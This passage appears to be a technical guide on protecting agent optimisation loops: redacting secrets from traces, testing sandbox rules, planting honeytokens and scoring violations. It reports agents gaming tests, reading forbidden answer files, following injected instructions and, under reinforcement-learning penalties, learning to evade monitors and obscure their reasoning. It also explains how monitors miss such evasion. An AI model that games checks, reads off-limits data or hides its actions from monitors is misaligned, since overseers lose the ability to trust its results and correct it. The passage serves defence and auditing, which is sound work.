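The most dependable method is known-value matching, which searches the text for secrets on a list. The program that controls the loop can build this list from the credentials it issues. The search will then find a secret such as `maple7river` anywhere, even in the middle of a sentence. The list should include common encodings of each value, because a program that puts a password into a web address may write some of its characters as codes. Short, ordinary values cause false matches. If a database's password is `test`, the redactor will replace every "test" in a coding trace. The list itself contains secrets, so it must stay outside both sandboxes.

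Known-value matching misses any key that nobody knew was there, but a format pattern can find one if it has a recognisable shape. For example, the invented GitLab token in GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* starts with `glpat-`. A pattern can also find a secret by the text around it, such as by matching whatever follows `password=`.

Many secrets have no distinctive format. The security company Hush Security examined about 82,000 public configuration files for coding agents and found a credential written directly into 12 per cent of the places meant for one. According to Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files* (2026), 55 per cent of these credentials had no format that would identify a vendor.

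Entropy detectors look for strings that seem random. Shannon entropy measures how varied the characters in a string are:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the string's characters that are character *i*. In a string of 16 distinct characters, each has a share of 1/16 and contributes 1/16 × 4 = 0.25, so the total is 4.0 bits per character. In the word "password", the letter *s* has a share of 2/8 and contributes 0.5, and the other six letters each have a share of 1/8 and contribute 0.375, so the total is 2.75. A detector with a threshold of 3.5 therefore flags the 16-character string but not "password".

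It also misses `maple7river`, which scores 3.10. This threshold cannot catch any password of 11 characters or fewer, however random, because a string of *n* characters has an entropy of at most log₂ *n*, and log₂ 11 is 3.46. But it often flags the 40-character identifiers that Git gives to commits, which usually score about 3.7 and are common in coding traces. The measure also ignores the order of characters, so the first 16 letters of the alphabet score 4.0.

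A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to identify whether a string is a secret, using the context around it. It could recognise the password in "I'll log in with maple7river", which has low entropy and no fixed format. It is slower than pattern matching, and its mistakes are harder to predict. It also has to read the secret, so an operator who uses another company's model as the classifier sends the secret to that company.

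| Detector | `password=maple7river` | The same password in a sentence | A GitLab token | A Git commit identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known values | Catches it if it is on the list | Catches it if it is on the list | Catches it if it is on the list | Ignores it |
| Patterns | Catches it from the label | Misses it | Catches it from the prefix | Ignores it |
| Entropy above 3.5 | Misses the password | Misses it | Usually catches it | Usually flags it wrongly |
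| Trained classifier | Probably catches it | May catch it | Probably catches it | Depends on its training |

These methods work better together. When a pattern finds `maple7river` after `password=`, the redactor can add the value to its list and find it in the sentence too. It should then process the whole trace again, because the sentence may come before the labelled copy.

Some scanners also check whether a secret works. QDash's *Credential Scanning*, a manual page from one software project, describes using gitleaks to match patterns before a commit and TruffleHog to report only verified secrets from the project's history. Verification reduces false alarms, but it is a poor way to decide what to redact. A scanner cannot log in to a database on a private network to verify its password, so redacting only verified secrets would leave that password in the trace.

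### Secrets in saved approvals

In November 2026, the security company Apiiro published a study of `.claude/settings.local.json`, a file that few developers would think of as a log. Claude Code saves an allow rule there when a user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again". If the rule records the exact command, it includes any password typed into that command, in plain text. iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* reports that Apiiro reproduced this with two current models and attributed it to Claude Code, not to the model.

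Apiiro found 104,185 copies of the file on public GitHub, of which 1,122 contained at least one real secret. The secrets included 379 database passwords, 43 server logins and 23 AWS keys. Apiiro then added older versions of the file, settings that teams share on purpose and saved agent transcripts, which brought the total to 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. Most of the files belonged to individual developers, but 63 organisations were affected, including one that had exposed the owner's password for a medical-records database.

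According to Reed (2026), in *SecBlog Weekly 011*, Apiiro counted a secret as real if an AI reviewer accepted it and it either had a known provider's format or was a password next to a public host. Apiiro didn't try any of the secrets, so some may have been expired or false, but one organisation confirmed that its key was live.

GitGuardian, another security company, published a much larger count on 9 November. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) explains that the two companies measured different things.

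| | Apiiro | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| What it searched | Public GitHub on 1–3 November 2026 | Everything uploaded to GitHub from January 2025 to 7 November 2026 |
| Distinct secrets | 2,539 | 31,088 |
| Repositories | 1,994 | 23,276 |
| Secrets known to work | One, confirmed by its owner | 5,343 when GitGuardian detected them |

GitGuardian's monthly count peaked at 12,535 in April 2026 and had fallen to 959 by October. GitGuardian doesn't know why.

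These leaks are rare, which made them easy to overlook. UpGuard analysed 18,470 of these files for an earlier study of permissions and described them as containing no credentials. At Apiiro's rate of 1.1 per cent, about 200 of the files would have contained a credential.

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, responded on Hacker News, "Historically Claude Code has not done secret scrubbing," and said Anthropic was looking for ways to prevent the problem. The team planned to try basic secret scanning and to have auto mode, which uses a model to review actions, catch such commands. He also recommended auto mode over hand-written permission rules, but acknowledged a reader's point that the same exposure could occur in auto mode.

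Cherny argued that people must have created the exposed files by hand, because Claude Code tells Git to ignore the file when it creates one. GitGuardian disputes this because, in the about 3,000 occurrences it reviewed, every secret was in a rule with the exact form that the approval prompt writes. Even when Claude Code tells Git to ignore the file, that instruction is stored in the developer's personal Git settings, so it doesn't protect a copy of the project on another machine. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* also reports that Claude co-authored the commit that changed the file in 539 of 1,105 affected repositories.

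Nobody clicks approval prompts in an unattended loop, but its traces record the same kind of commands. Copying a repository from a developer's machine may also bring the settings file into the candidate's container. The file can also leave a machine without Git. Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* warns that a package published to the npm registry can include it, and in April Lakera found credentials in 33 such files across 30 packages.

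GitLab recommends two checks that its server runs when a developer pushes code, either of which can reject the push. A rule on file names rejects `settings.local.json` whatever it contains, so it blocks even an ordinary password in that file. A content scan covers other files, but catches only secrets it recognises. Both are useful, because Apiiro also found secrets in agents' memory files and in notes the agents had written about deployments. The name rule checks only newly added files, so the operator has to remove existing copies first.

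Apiiro advises putting the secret in an environment variable and typing only the variable's name into the command. The trace then contains `$DATABASE_URL`, and the shell fills in the value. Spence's tool works this way too, but he warns that the command still receives the value and may print it.

### Precision and recall

Two numbers describe how well a detector works. Precision is the share of its alarms that are real secrets, and recall is the share of real secrets that it finds:

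$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}\qquad\text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

*TP* is the number of secrets the detector finds, *FP* is the number of harmless strings it flags, and *FN* is the number of secrets it misses.

Apiiro's comparison gives a rough measure of recall for two widely used scanners, counted by file:

| Scanner | Files flagged, out of 1,122 | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| gitleaks | 564 | 50% |
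| TruffleHog | 643 | 57% |
| Either one | 907 | 81% |

Running both scanners is worthwhile because they overlap surprisingly little, but together they still miss 215 files. Apiiro says a typical missed password is "an ordinary word in an ordinary command line". It may follow `PGPASSWORD=`, which sets a database password, or an option of a login program. Patterns for those few positions would catch many such cases without analysing the password itself.

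The true recall is probably lower. Apiiro's own detector decided which files belonged in the 1,122, so secrets that all three methods missed aren't counted. A scanner also gets full credit for a file if it finds one of the two secrets in it. The files are settings files rather than full traces, which contain much more program output and fewer neat commands. An operator can measure recall on real traces by planting fake secrets in them.

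Apiiro's figures don't measure the scanners' precision, which can be poor when secrets are rare. If a detector found 90 per cent of the files that contain secrets and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the others, it would correctly flag about 1,010 of Apiiro's 104,185 files and wrongly flag about 5,150, so only about 16 per cent of the flagged files would contain secrets.

Developers would not accept a commit-blocking scanner with that false-alarm rate, because each false alarm interrupts their work. False alarms matter less in redaction, since it replaces a string and the run continues. The operator can therefore favour recall over precision, as long as the placeholder keeps the information the optimiser needs.

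### Redacting without hiding the failure

The optimiser reads traces to find out why a run failed, and redaction can remove the evidence it needs. In the example, deleting every line that contains a password would also delete the connection error, leaving a failed test with no visible cause. In the Meta-Harness experiment, an optimiser with raw traces did far better than one with written summaries. The experiment did not test redacted traces, but its result is a good reason to replace only the secret values and keep the text around them.

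Replacing every secret with the same word can also hide the cause. Suppose the settings file contains one password and the test uses another. If both become `[REDACTED]`, they look identical. Consistent placeholders give each value its own label:

```
settings.py:        password=[DB_PASSWORD_1]
connection failed:  user=app password=[DB_PASSWORD_2]
```

The optimiser can now see that the test is using a different password from the one in the settings, although it can't read either. The redactor keeps a table of values and labels and follows a simple procedure:

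```
redact(trace):
    add to the table every value that a detector finds in the trace
    give each new value its own label
    for each value in the table, longest first:
        replace every copy of the value with its label
    return trace
```

The redactor replaces the longest secrets first because one secret may contain another. If it replaced the shorter one first, part of the longer one would remain in the text.

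Labels that stay the same across runs are even more useful. If the same label appears in 40 failed runs, the cause is probably an expired credential, not the candidates. The redactor can keep labels consistent without a shared table by computing them with a keyed hash, which turns a value and a private key into a fixed string. An ordinary hash is less safe because anyone could hash a list of common passwords and look for a match.

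Even a consistent placeholder hides failures that depend on the secret's value. For example, a password containing `@` can break a database address because the program treats that character as the end of the password. The redactor could add a note such as "contains a reserved character". Each note makes the password slightly easier to guess, so the redactor should add one only for a property known to cause failures.

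An optimiser may copy the placeholder for a redacted secret into a candidate's code. The login then fails, which wastes a run but exposes nothing. If placeholders have a distinctive form, such as capitals in square brackets, the loop can reject these candidates before running them.

Text redaction doesn't remove secrets that appear in images. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reports a leak that affected more than 300 organisations and included billing records. A coding agent that tests web pages may take screenshots that show passwords or anything else on the page. Unless the optimiser needs the images, the simplest protection is to leave them out of the stored trace.

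### Hiding test labels

Papers on optimisation also use "redaction" to mean hiding the expected answers to test questions. This serves a different purpose, since anyone who obtains a leaked credential can misuse it, whereas a leaked answer only makes the score unreliable. It also needs a different method, because the scoring program has to read the answers.

Secret detectors are little use for labels, because they rely on a recognisable format or high entropy and the expected answer may be just "yes" or 3. Replacing every "yes" would also ruin the trace. The loop should instead withhold the whole field, as SPEAR does with the input text of its validation examples. Test labels can't be revoked like an exposed password, so if an optimiser has seen them, the only repair is to discard the score and use new test questions.

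Removing every password from a trace does not remove the expected answers, and a benchmark file may still contain a working key after its answers are removed.

### Redaction and tool bans together

Redaction limits what text reveals, while bans limit what an agent can do or send. The table shows how each applies to the database password in the example, assuming the bans cover unapproved network connections.

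| Protection | What happens to the password | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | It reaches the model, the traces and perhaps later candidates | Log in to the database, change its data or send the password to a stranger |
| Redaction only | The model and the traces get a placeholder | Run programs that already have the password, delete files, look up answers |
| Tool bans only | It reaches the model's provider, the traces and perhaps a training set | Only what the remaining tools permit, which excludes contacting the database or a stranger |
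| Both | The model and the traces get a placeholder, unless the detectors miss it | Only what the remaining tools permit |

Redaction alone is weak protection because a program can use a password without printing it. The project's tests already have access to the database, so an agent that can edit and run them can change the data while every trace shows a placeholder in place of the password.

Bans alone are weak protection because secrets can also leak through the prompt. A network ban stops commands in the sandbox from contacting outside servers, but the harness still sends every tool result to the model's provider. If a tool result contains a password and the loop later publishes its logs, the password leaks without the agent making a forbidden call.

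Redaction requires limits on reading, so that the optimiser cannot open the unredacted traces or the redactor's table. Redaction is still needed for permitted tools, because their output can contain secrets, such as a password in a test runner's error message. A check before each file access can help both to limit reading and to keep secrets out of outputs. SonarSource's *Secrets scanning* describes a hook that runs before a coding agent reads or writes a file, to keep secrets out of prompts.

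When time is short, the bans and the emptied environment should come first, since they don't depend on recognising a secret. Known-value matching is a sensible next step because the credentials the loop issued are already known. Patterns and classifiers can then look for any other secrets.

### Revoking what has leaked

Neither measure helps once a secret has leaked, so the operator has to revoke it and issue a new one. Apiiro advises replacing every credential the settings file has ever held, and doing so before cleaning up, because deleting the file doesn't remove it from the repository's history or from other people's copies of the project.

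Such copies are common. Hush Security checked up to seven earlier versions of each of 7,681 configurations that contained credentials, and found 243 where someone had removed a secret from the current file but left it in the history. GitGuardian found a single Cloudflare token in 559 versions of one public container image. Waiting for a credential to expire often doesn't help, because 80 per cent of the secrets for which Hush could establish an expiry policy did not expire by default.

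The redactor should report the label and location of each secret it detects, but not the value. If it catches a password in a tool result before the harness sends the prompt, the operator can fix the test that printed it. If it finds the password only in a stored trace, the model's provider has already received it, and the operator should revoke the password even though the redactor has removed it from the trace.

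## Auditing the rules and scoring violations

A deny rule that never matches, or a sandbox that failed to start, leaves no sign in the scores. The operator therefore has to test the restrictions before the run and look for violations during it. The operator also has to set a policy for how a violation affects a candidate's chance of selection, because a candidate that breaks a rule may well have the best score.

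### Testing the restrictions before the run

For each tool class, the operator can attempt one harmless forbidden action and confirm that it fails.

| Tool class | Harmless test | Evidence that the restriction works |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | Print one word, in a role that should have no shell | The tool is missing or the harness refuses the call |
| Network | Request a blank page from a server the operator controls | The server's log has no entry |
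| Write | Create an empty file next to the scoring script | The file doesn't exist afterwards |
| Delete | Delete a dummy file in a protected folder | The file is still there |
| Read | Open a dummy file in the folder with the expected answers | The agent's side receives an error and no text |

An action's failure is weak evidence that a restriction works unless the same action succeeds without the restriction. The network test, for example, also fails if the operator's server is down, so the operator should first request the page from outside the sandbox.

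A fixed script should make these attempts, because a model asked to break a rule may decline, which leaves the rule untested. The script should send some calls through the harness as if the model had requested them and make others from inside the sandbox, since permission rules and sandboxes cover different routes to the same file. It has to run in both the optimiser's and the candidate's environments. If any forbidden action succeeds, the loop should not start. The test takes seconds, so the loop can repeat it after every upgrade and in every new container.

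When two layers block the same action, the test passes even if one of them is broken. To check both, the operator can switch off one layer at a time in a disposable copy of the environment.

### Watching the run

During the run, the harness and the proxy should log every refused call with the role, the candidate's version, the tool, the target and the rule that applied. They should keep the log outside both sandboxes. An empty log may mean that no agent tried anything forbidden or that logging has stopped. To check that logging still works, the program that controls the loop can make one harmless forbidden call in each round and confirm that it appears in the log.

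Refusal logs don't cover forbidden actions that succeeded. The controlling program can detect some of these by comparing the protected files before and after each run. This comparison detects a changed scoring script no matter which program changed it, but it misses files that an agent only read and changes that the agent reversed before the run ended.

An operator can detect forbidden reading by planting a fake key in a place the agent should not open, then searching the run's outputs for it. Security teams call such decoys honeytokens. *PHANTOM* (2026) traces the idea to Spitzner, whose categories included fake accounts, files and credentials. *Optional Traps* (2026) explains that decoys work because they have no production purpose, so any interaction with one is suspect, though it may still be accidental.

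If each location has its own fake key, the operator can tell which restriction failed. A key in a raw tool result means the agent reached the forbidden location. If the key is also in the stored trace, redaction failed. A key in a new candidate's code means the optimiser copied it, and one in the proxy's log means something tried to send it out. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) identifies printed output and environment variables as channels that existing detectors don't cover, so both are worth searching.

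Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, estimate the chance that a planted key exposes a leak. Suppose the model can see *m* real keys and *k* fake ones, and someone who can't tell them apart makes it leak one at random. If the detector misses a share *β* of leaked fakes, then

$$\Pr(\text{detect})=\frac{k}{m+k}(1-\beta)$$

With one real key, four fakes and a miss rate of 10 per cent, the chance that a leaked key is a fake and the search catches it is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent. If a credential proxy keeps every real key out of sight, the chance rises to 90 per cent. This treats every key as equally likely to leak, which Chauhan and Revankar call a modelling assumption, and it fails if a label shows which key is real. Their small, preliminary experiments also found that searching for a key's exact text detected leaks poorly, partly because a leaked key may be in another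 encoding. The search should therefore cover common encodings, as a redactor's does.

The method can also detect answer retrieval. If a forbidden file contains a deliberately wrong answer, a candidate that gives the same wrong answer has probably read the file. An authoring error in Wahi's contract suite served this purpose.

### The RSI-Opt audit

In *RSI-Opt*, Lu, Sun and Lin (2026) audited the tool calls of a complete optimisation loop. The candidates are coding agents that adjust how a neural network trains, and the optimiser, called a meta-agent, rewrites their prompt, written advice and code library between runs. The harness records every tool call, and a scan searched these records for paths outside each agent's own workspace, excluding those in the Python installation.

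| Role | Transcripts | Tool calls | Flagged calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 528 | 18,895 | 1 |
| Meta-agents | 20 | 949 | 12 |

The review found that no candidate had directly read another run, the task scripts, data, logs or credentials. The meta-agents' calls were about 240 times as likely to be flagged, so auditing only the candidates would have missed almost everything of interest.

In the first generation, before Lu, Sun and Lin added file restrictions, two meta-agents read example files from a related project. One file concerned a task the experiments never used. The other described a task reserved for the final test, so the researchers barred the resulting policy and its one descendant from further selection. The calls flagged after the restrictions turned up nothing useful. Some listed folders that showed only the agent's own files or appeared empty. Two meta-agents searched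 the computer for public image datasets to use in small experiments, but found only library files before the searches timed out.

Removing the exposed policy may not have removed its influence, because meta-agents could read scores and change notes from other branches. Lu, Sun and Lin acknowledge this, and describe their counts as "not a guarantee about unlogged actions or information flow". For example, the candidates' code runs inside the training process, and a log of tool calls doesn't record every file that imported code opens. The agents' own notes would not supply all the missing information, since nine of the 20 meta-agents ran out of calls or time before writing one.

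### What a clean audit supports

An audit that finds no violations limits how common they can be. Suppose that every run has the same probability *p* of a violation and that the runs are independent. The chance that all *n* runs are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

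The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For the 528 candidate transcripts, the bound is 0.57 per cent. If that were the true rate, a violation would be unlikely in any single run, but a loop of 528 more runs would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Twenty clean meta-agent transcripts would have given a bound of about 14 per cent.

The runs are probably not independent, because those with the same policy share a prompt and a code library, and later policies inherit from earlier ones. In the extreme case where all runs of a policy behave alike, the search's 21 policies would count as 21 observations, and the bound would be about 13 per cent. Counting the 18,895 calls instead would give a bound of 0.016 per cent, but calls within one run depend on each other even more than runs do. The bound also describes only the candidates that the loop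 has already tested, and the next round will produce different ones.

Incomplete logging weakens the result further. If the audit detects only a share *d* of violations, the bound becomes 3/(*dn*). An audit that detects half of them could rule out only rates above 1.14 per cent. If the harness never logs a kind of action, *d* is zero for that kind and a clean audit gives no bound.

### Judging a run by its effects

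*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much a rule-based audit misses. It tested 13 models on 716 tasks, each in a fresh Docker container with a realistic software project and a reasonable request. In 289 tasks, the project files or tool outputs contain malicious instructions. Another 186 have no attacker but offer a risky shortcut. In the other 241, something in the workspace warns that carrying out the request directly would be unsafe.

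One shortcut task asks the agent to clear out a project's old files. A safe tool moves them into quarantine, while a faster one empties a cache that other projects share. An agent that uses the faster tool may report success, so the benchmark scores the commands and the changed files rather than the final message.

Fixed rules first check for harmful commands, tool calls and changes. A language model then checks for harm the rules missed, such as a damaging sequence of individually harmless steps, but it cannot overturn a violation the rules found. The table shows the share of runs with a violation for the best model, the worst model and GPT-5.4. It excludes runs where the agent failed to act or refused unnecessarily, so a model cannot lower its violation rate by doing nothing.

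| Model | All tasks | Malicious instructions | Risky shortcuts | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.7% | 43.7% | 60.2% | 63.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9% | 64.0% | 60.6% | 66.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.7% | 84.3% | 75.9% | 91.9% |

Across all 13 models tested, agents caused harm almost as often without an attacker as with one. The rate was 68.3 per cent for risky shortcuts and 70.1 per cent for malicious instructions. These rates don't predict how often a current agent does damage in ordinary work, because every test task contains a hazard and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

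The results also suggest that a loop rewarding only task completion would have given two thirds of its rewards to harmful runs, since agents completed 3,869 runs with a violation and 1,925 without one. The judge sometimes accepted an agent's claim that it had finished, so a real test suite might give a different proportion.

The fixed rules caught 69.8 per cent of the 6,015 harmful runs, and the language model found the rest. Hu and colleagues checked 360 of the runs that had needed the language model and agreed with 350 of its labels. If RSI-Opt's scan had the same detection rate as the fixed rules, its bound would rise from 0.57 to 0.81 per cent.

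### Checking calls before they run

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a system that checks each tool call before it runs and returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or review. The system has 170 rules and can also use a language model to check anything the rules don't block. The table compares the system, with and without the language model, against a simple denylist on 300 test actions. A false alarm is any verdict other than "allow" on a safe action. A miss is "allow" or "warn" on an action that the system should block.

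| Checker | Correct verdicts | False alarms | Misses | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denylist of 50 text patterns | 49.3% | 0.0% | 88.4% | 0.05 ms |
| AgentTrust, rules only | 95.0% | 2.3% | 5.4% | 1.72 ms |
| AgentTrust with a language model | 88.0% | 9.0% | 0.8% | 1,461 ms |

The denylist's misses are the most striking figure because many operators would start with a similar list. AgentTrust's results are probably inflated, since Yang built both the system and the test set. Yang also used a second set of 630 actions, but added rules after seeing what the system had missed. The paper gives the accuracy on that set as both 96.7 and 95.4 per cent. Both sets consist of single actions, so they don't test AgentTrust's detector for dangerous sequences.

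AgentTrust runs in the same process as the agent, so when the candidate is a harness, the check would have to run outside the sandbox, like a redactor. An unattended loop would also have to treat a "review" verdict as a refusal.

Even a low false-alarm rate per call can make a false alarm likely over a whole run. RSI-Opt's candidates made about 36 tool calls each. If false alarms are independent and occur at the benchmark's rate, a run of 36 safe calls has a 57 per cent chance of at least one false alarm with the rules alone, and a 97 per cent chance with the language model. A flagged call therefore needs confirmation before it counts against a candidate.

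### Disqualification or a penalty

Once the loop has confirmed a violation, it can disqualify the candidate or subtract a penalty from its score. With a score *s*, *v* violations and a penalty of *λ* for each, the adjusted score is

$$S=s-\lambda v$$

Suppose candidate A scores 0.62 with no violations and candidate B scores 0.81 with two. If the penalty per violation, *λ*, is 0.05, B still wins by 0.71 to 0.62. The candidates tie when 0.81 − 2*λ* = 0.62, so B wins only if *λ* is below 0.095.

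The operator has to set the penalty before knowing how far apart the scores will be. If scores run from 0 to 1, any penalty above 1 guarantees that a clean candidate beats one with a violation. This works like disqualification, except that a candidate with a violation can still win when no candidate is clean.

A penalty also makes sense only if the original score measures B's ability. If B looked up the answers, 0.81 doesn't measure that, and no subtraction will recover the score B would have earned honestly. The loop has to discard the result and, if B still seems promising, run B again with that route to the answers closed.

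The number of violations can be uncertain too. In the VeRO experiment, the judge's ten flags covered at most four incidents, so a penalty of 0.05 per violation would have totalled 0.50 if counted by flag, or at most 0.20 if counted by incident.

Disqualification avoids these calculations, but it makes false alarms more harmful and catches only violations that occur during the evaluation. A candidate that breaks a rule in 0.57 per cent of its runs has a 75 per cent chance of completing 50 runs without a violation.

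Mukherjee and Tanjim use both methods in MoMHa. Its gates reject forbidden code outright, and its score includes a safety term. This term has the same weight as accuracy, so a candidate can offset a 0.1 loss in safety with a 0.1 gain in accuracy. That trade may be acceptable for how a harness answers users' questions, but it makes no sense for tampering with the scoring script.

Disqualification is the better default for any violation that could have changed the score, exposed a real secret or affected something outside the sandbox. It should extend to the candidate's descendants, as it did in RSI-Opt. A penalty suits overuse of a resource, such as computing time, where the operator can set a deduction to match the excess.

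### Whether blocked attempts should count

A blocked attempt does no damage and doesn't raise the score, but it is still a warning, because the same candidate may succeed wherever a restriction is missing. Many blocked attempts are innocent, though, such as the RSI-Opt meta-agents' searches for public datasets. If every blocked attempt lowered the score, the loop might favour candidates that avoid useful tools, and a badly written rule would distort the whole search.

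A reasonable compromise is to log the first refusal without changing the score. If a candidate keeps trying to reach answers or credentials after a clear refusal, the loop can set it aside for review. The loop should report to the optimiser only that the candidate was set aside, because revealing which calls triggered the review would help the optimiser avoid detection.

### Penalties in reinforcement learning

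The case for penalising attempts is stronger in reinforcement learning, because training otherwise does little to remove a habit of searching for answers. A penalty would make these searches less probable, but it could also make the model better at hiding them. If a forbidden action adds *g* to the reward, and a monitor detects it with probability *q* and subtracts *λ*, the expected gain is

$$g-q\lambda$$

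When a violation lowers the model's expected reward, the model can improve its reward by giving up the action or by making it harder to detect. *hacktrace* (2026) describes the result as a feedback loop in which optimisation changes the behaviour that the monitor must detect.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, observed this with Qwen3-4B, a small model that could cheat on coding tasks by interfering with the tests. They penalised answers flagged by a monitor, which was either a language model that judged the answer or a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Most runs still ended in cheating. Weak or infrequent penalties had little effect, while stronger ones suppressed cheating but more often taught the model to evade the monitor. In the harshest set-up, 40 per cent of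 runs degenerated until the model gave only wrong answers.

When a language model judged answers during training, cheating answers more often included text that made them look legitimate. In the runs that Wong and colleagues examined, the judge's accuracy fell by 43 per cent, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34 per cent on the same answers. A second language model is therefore a poor independent check. Simulated monitors that made random mistakes worked better than real ones of similar accuracy, because their mistakes had no pattern for the model to learn.

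Wong and colleagues' model didn't write out its reasoning. For models that do, they cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that penalties based on monitoring a model's reasoning could fail to stop cheating and lead the model to obscure its reasoning.

Dropping flagged runs from training gives the model less information about the monitor. This stopped the model from changing its internal activity to evade the probe, but it still learned to cheat in ways the probe had always missed. Dropping runs flagged by the judge brought no benefit. Using easier tasks helped more consistently. Without any monitor, every run on the hardest set of tasks ended in cheating, compared with 60 per cent on the easiest. These results come from one small model and known loopholes, so the size of the effects may not carry over to larger models.

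Refusals by the sandbox are a safer basis for a penalty than a judge's opinion, because the log records any connection the kernel blocks, however the model describes its action. A small penalty for repeated refused calls is therefore defensible, provided that the model can't avoid it by using a route that the sandbox doesn't log. The operator can check for this with file comparisons and planted secrets that don't affect the reward. If refusals fall while these checks keep finding violations, the model has learned to break the rules without being logged.
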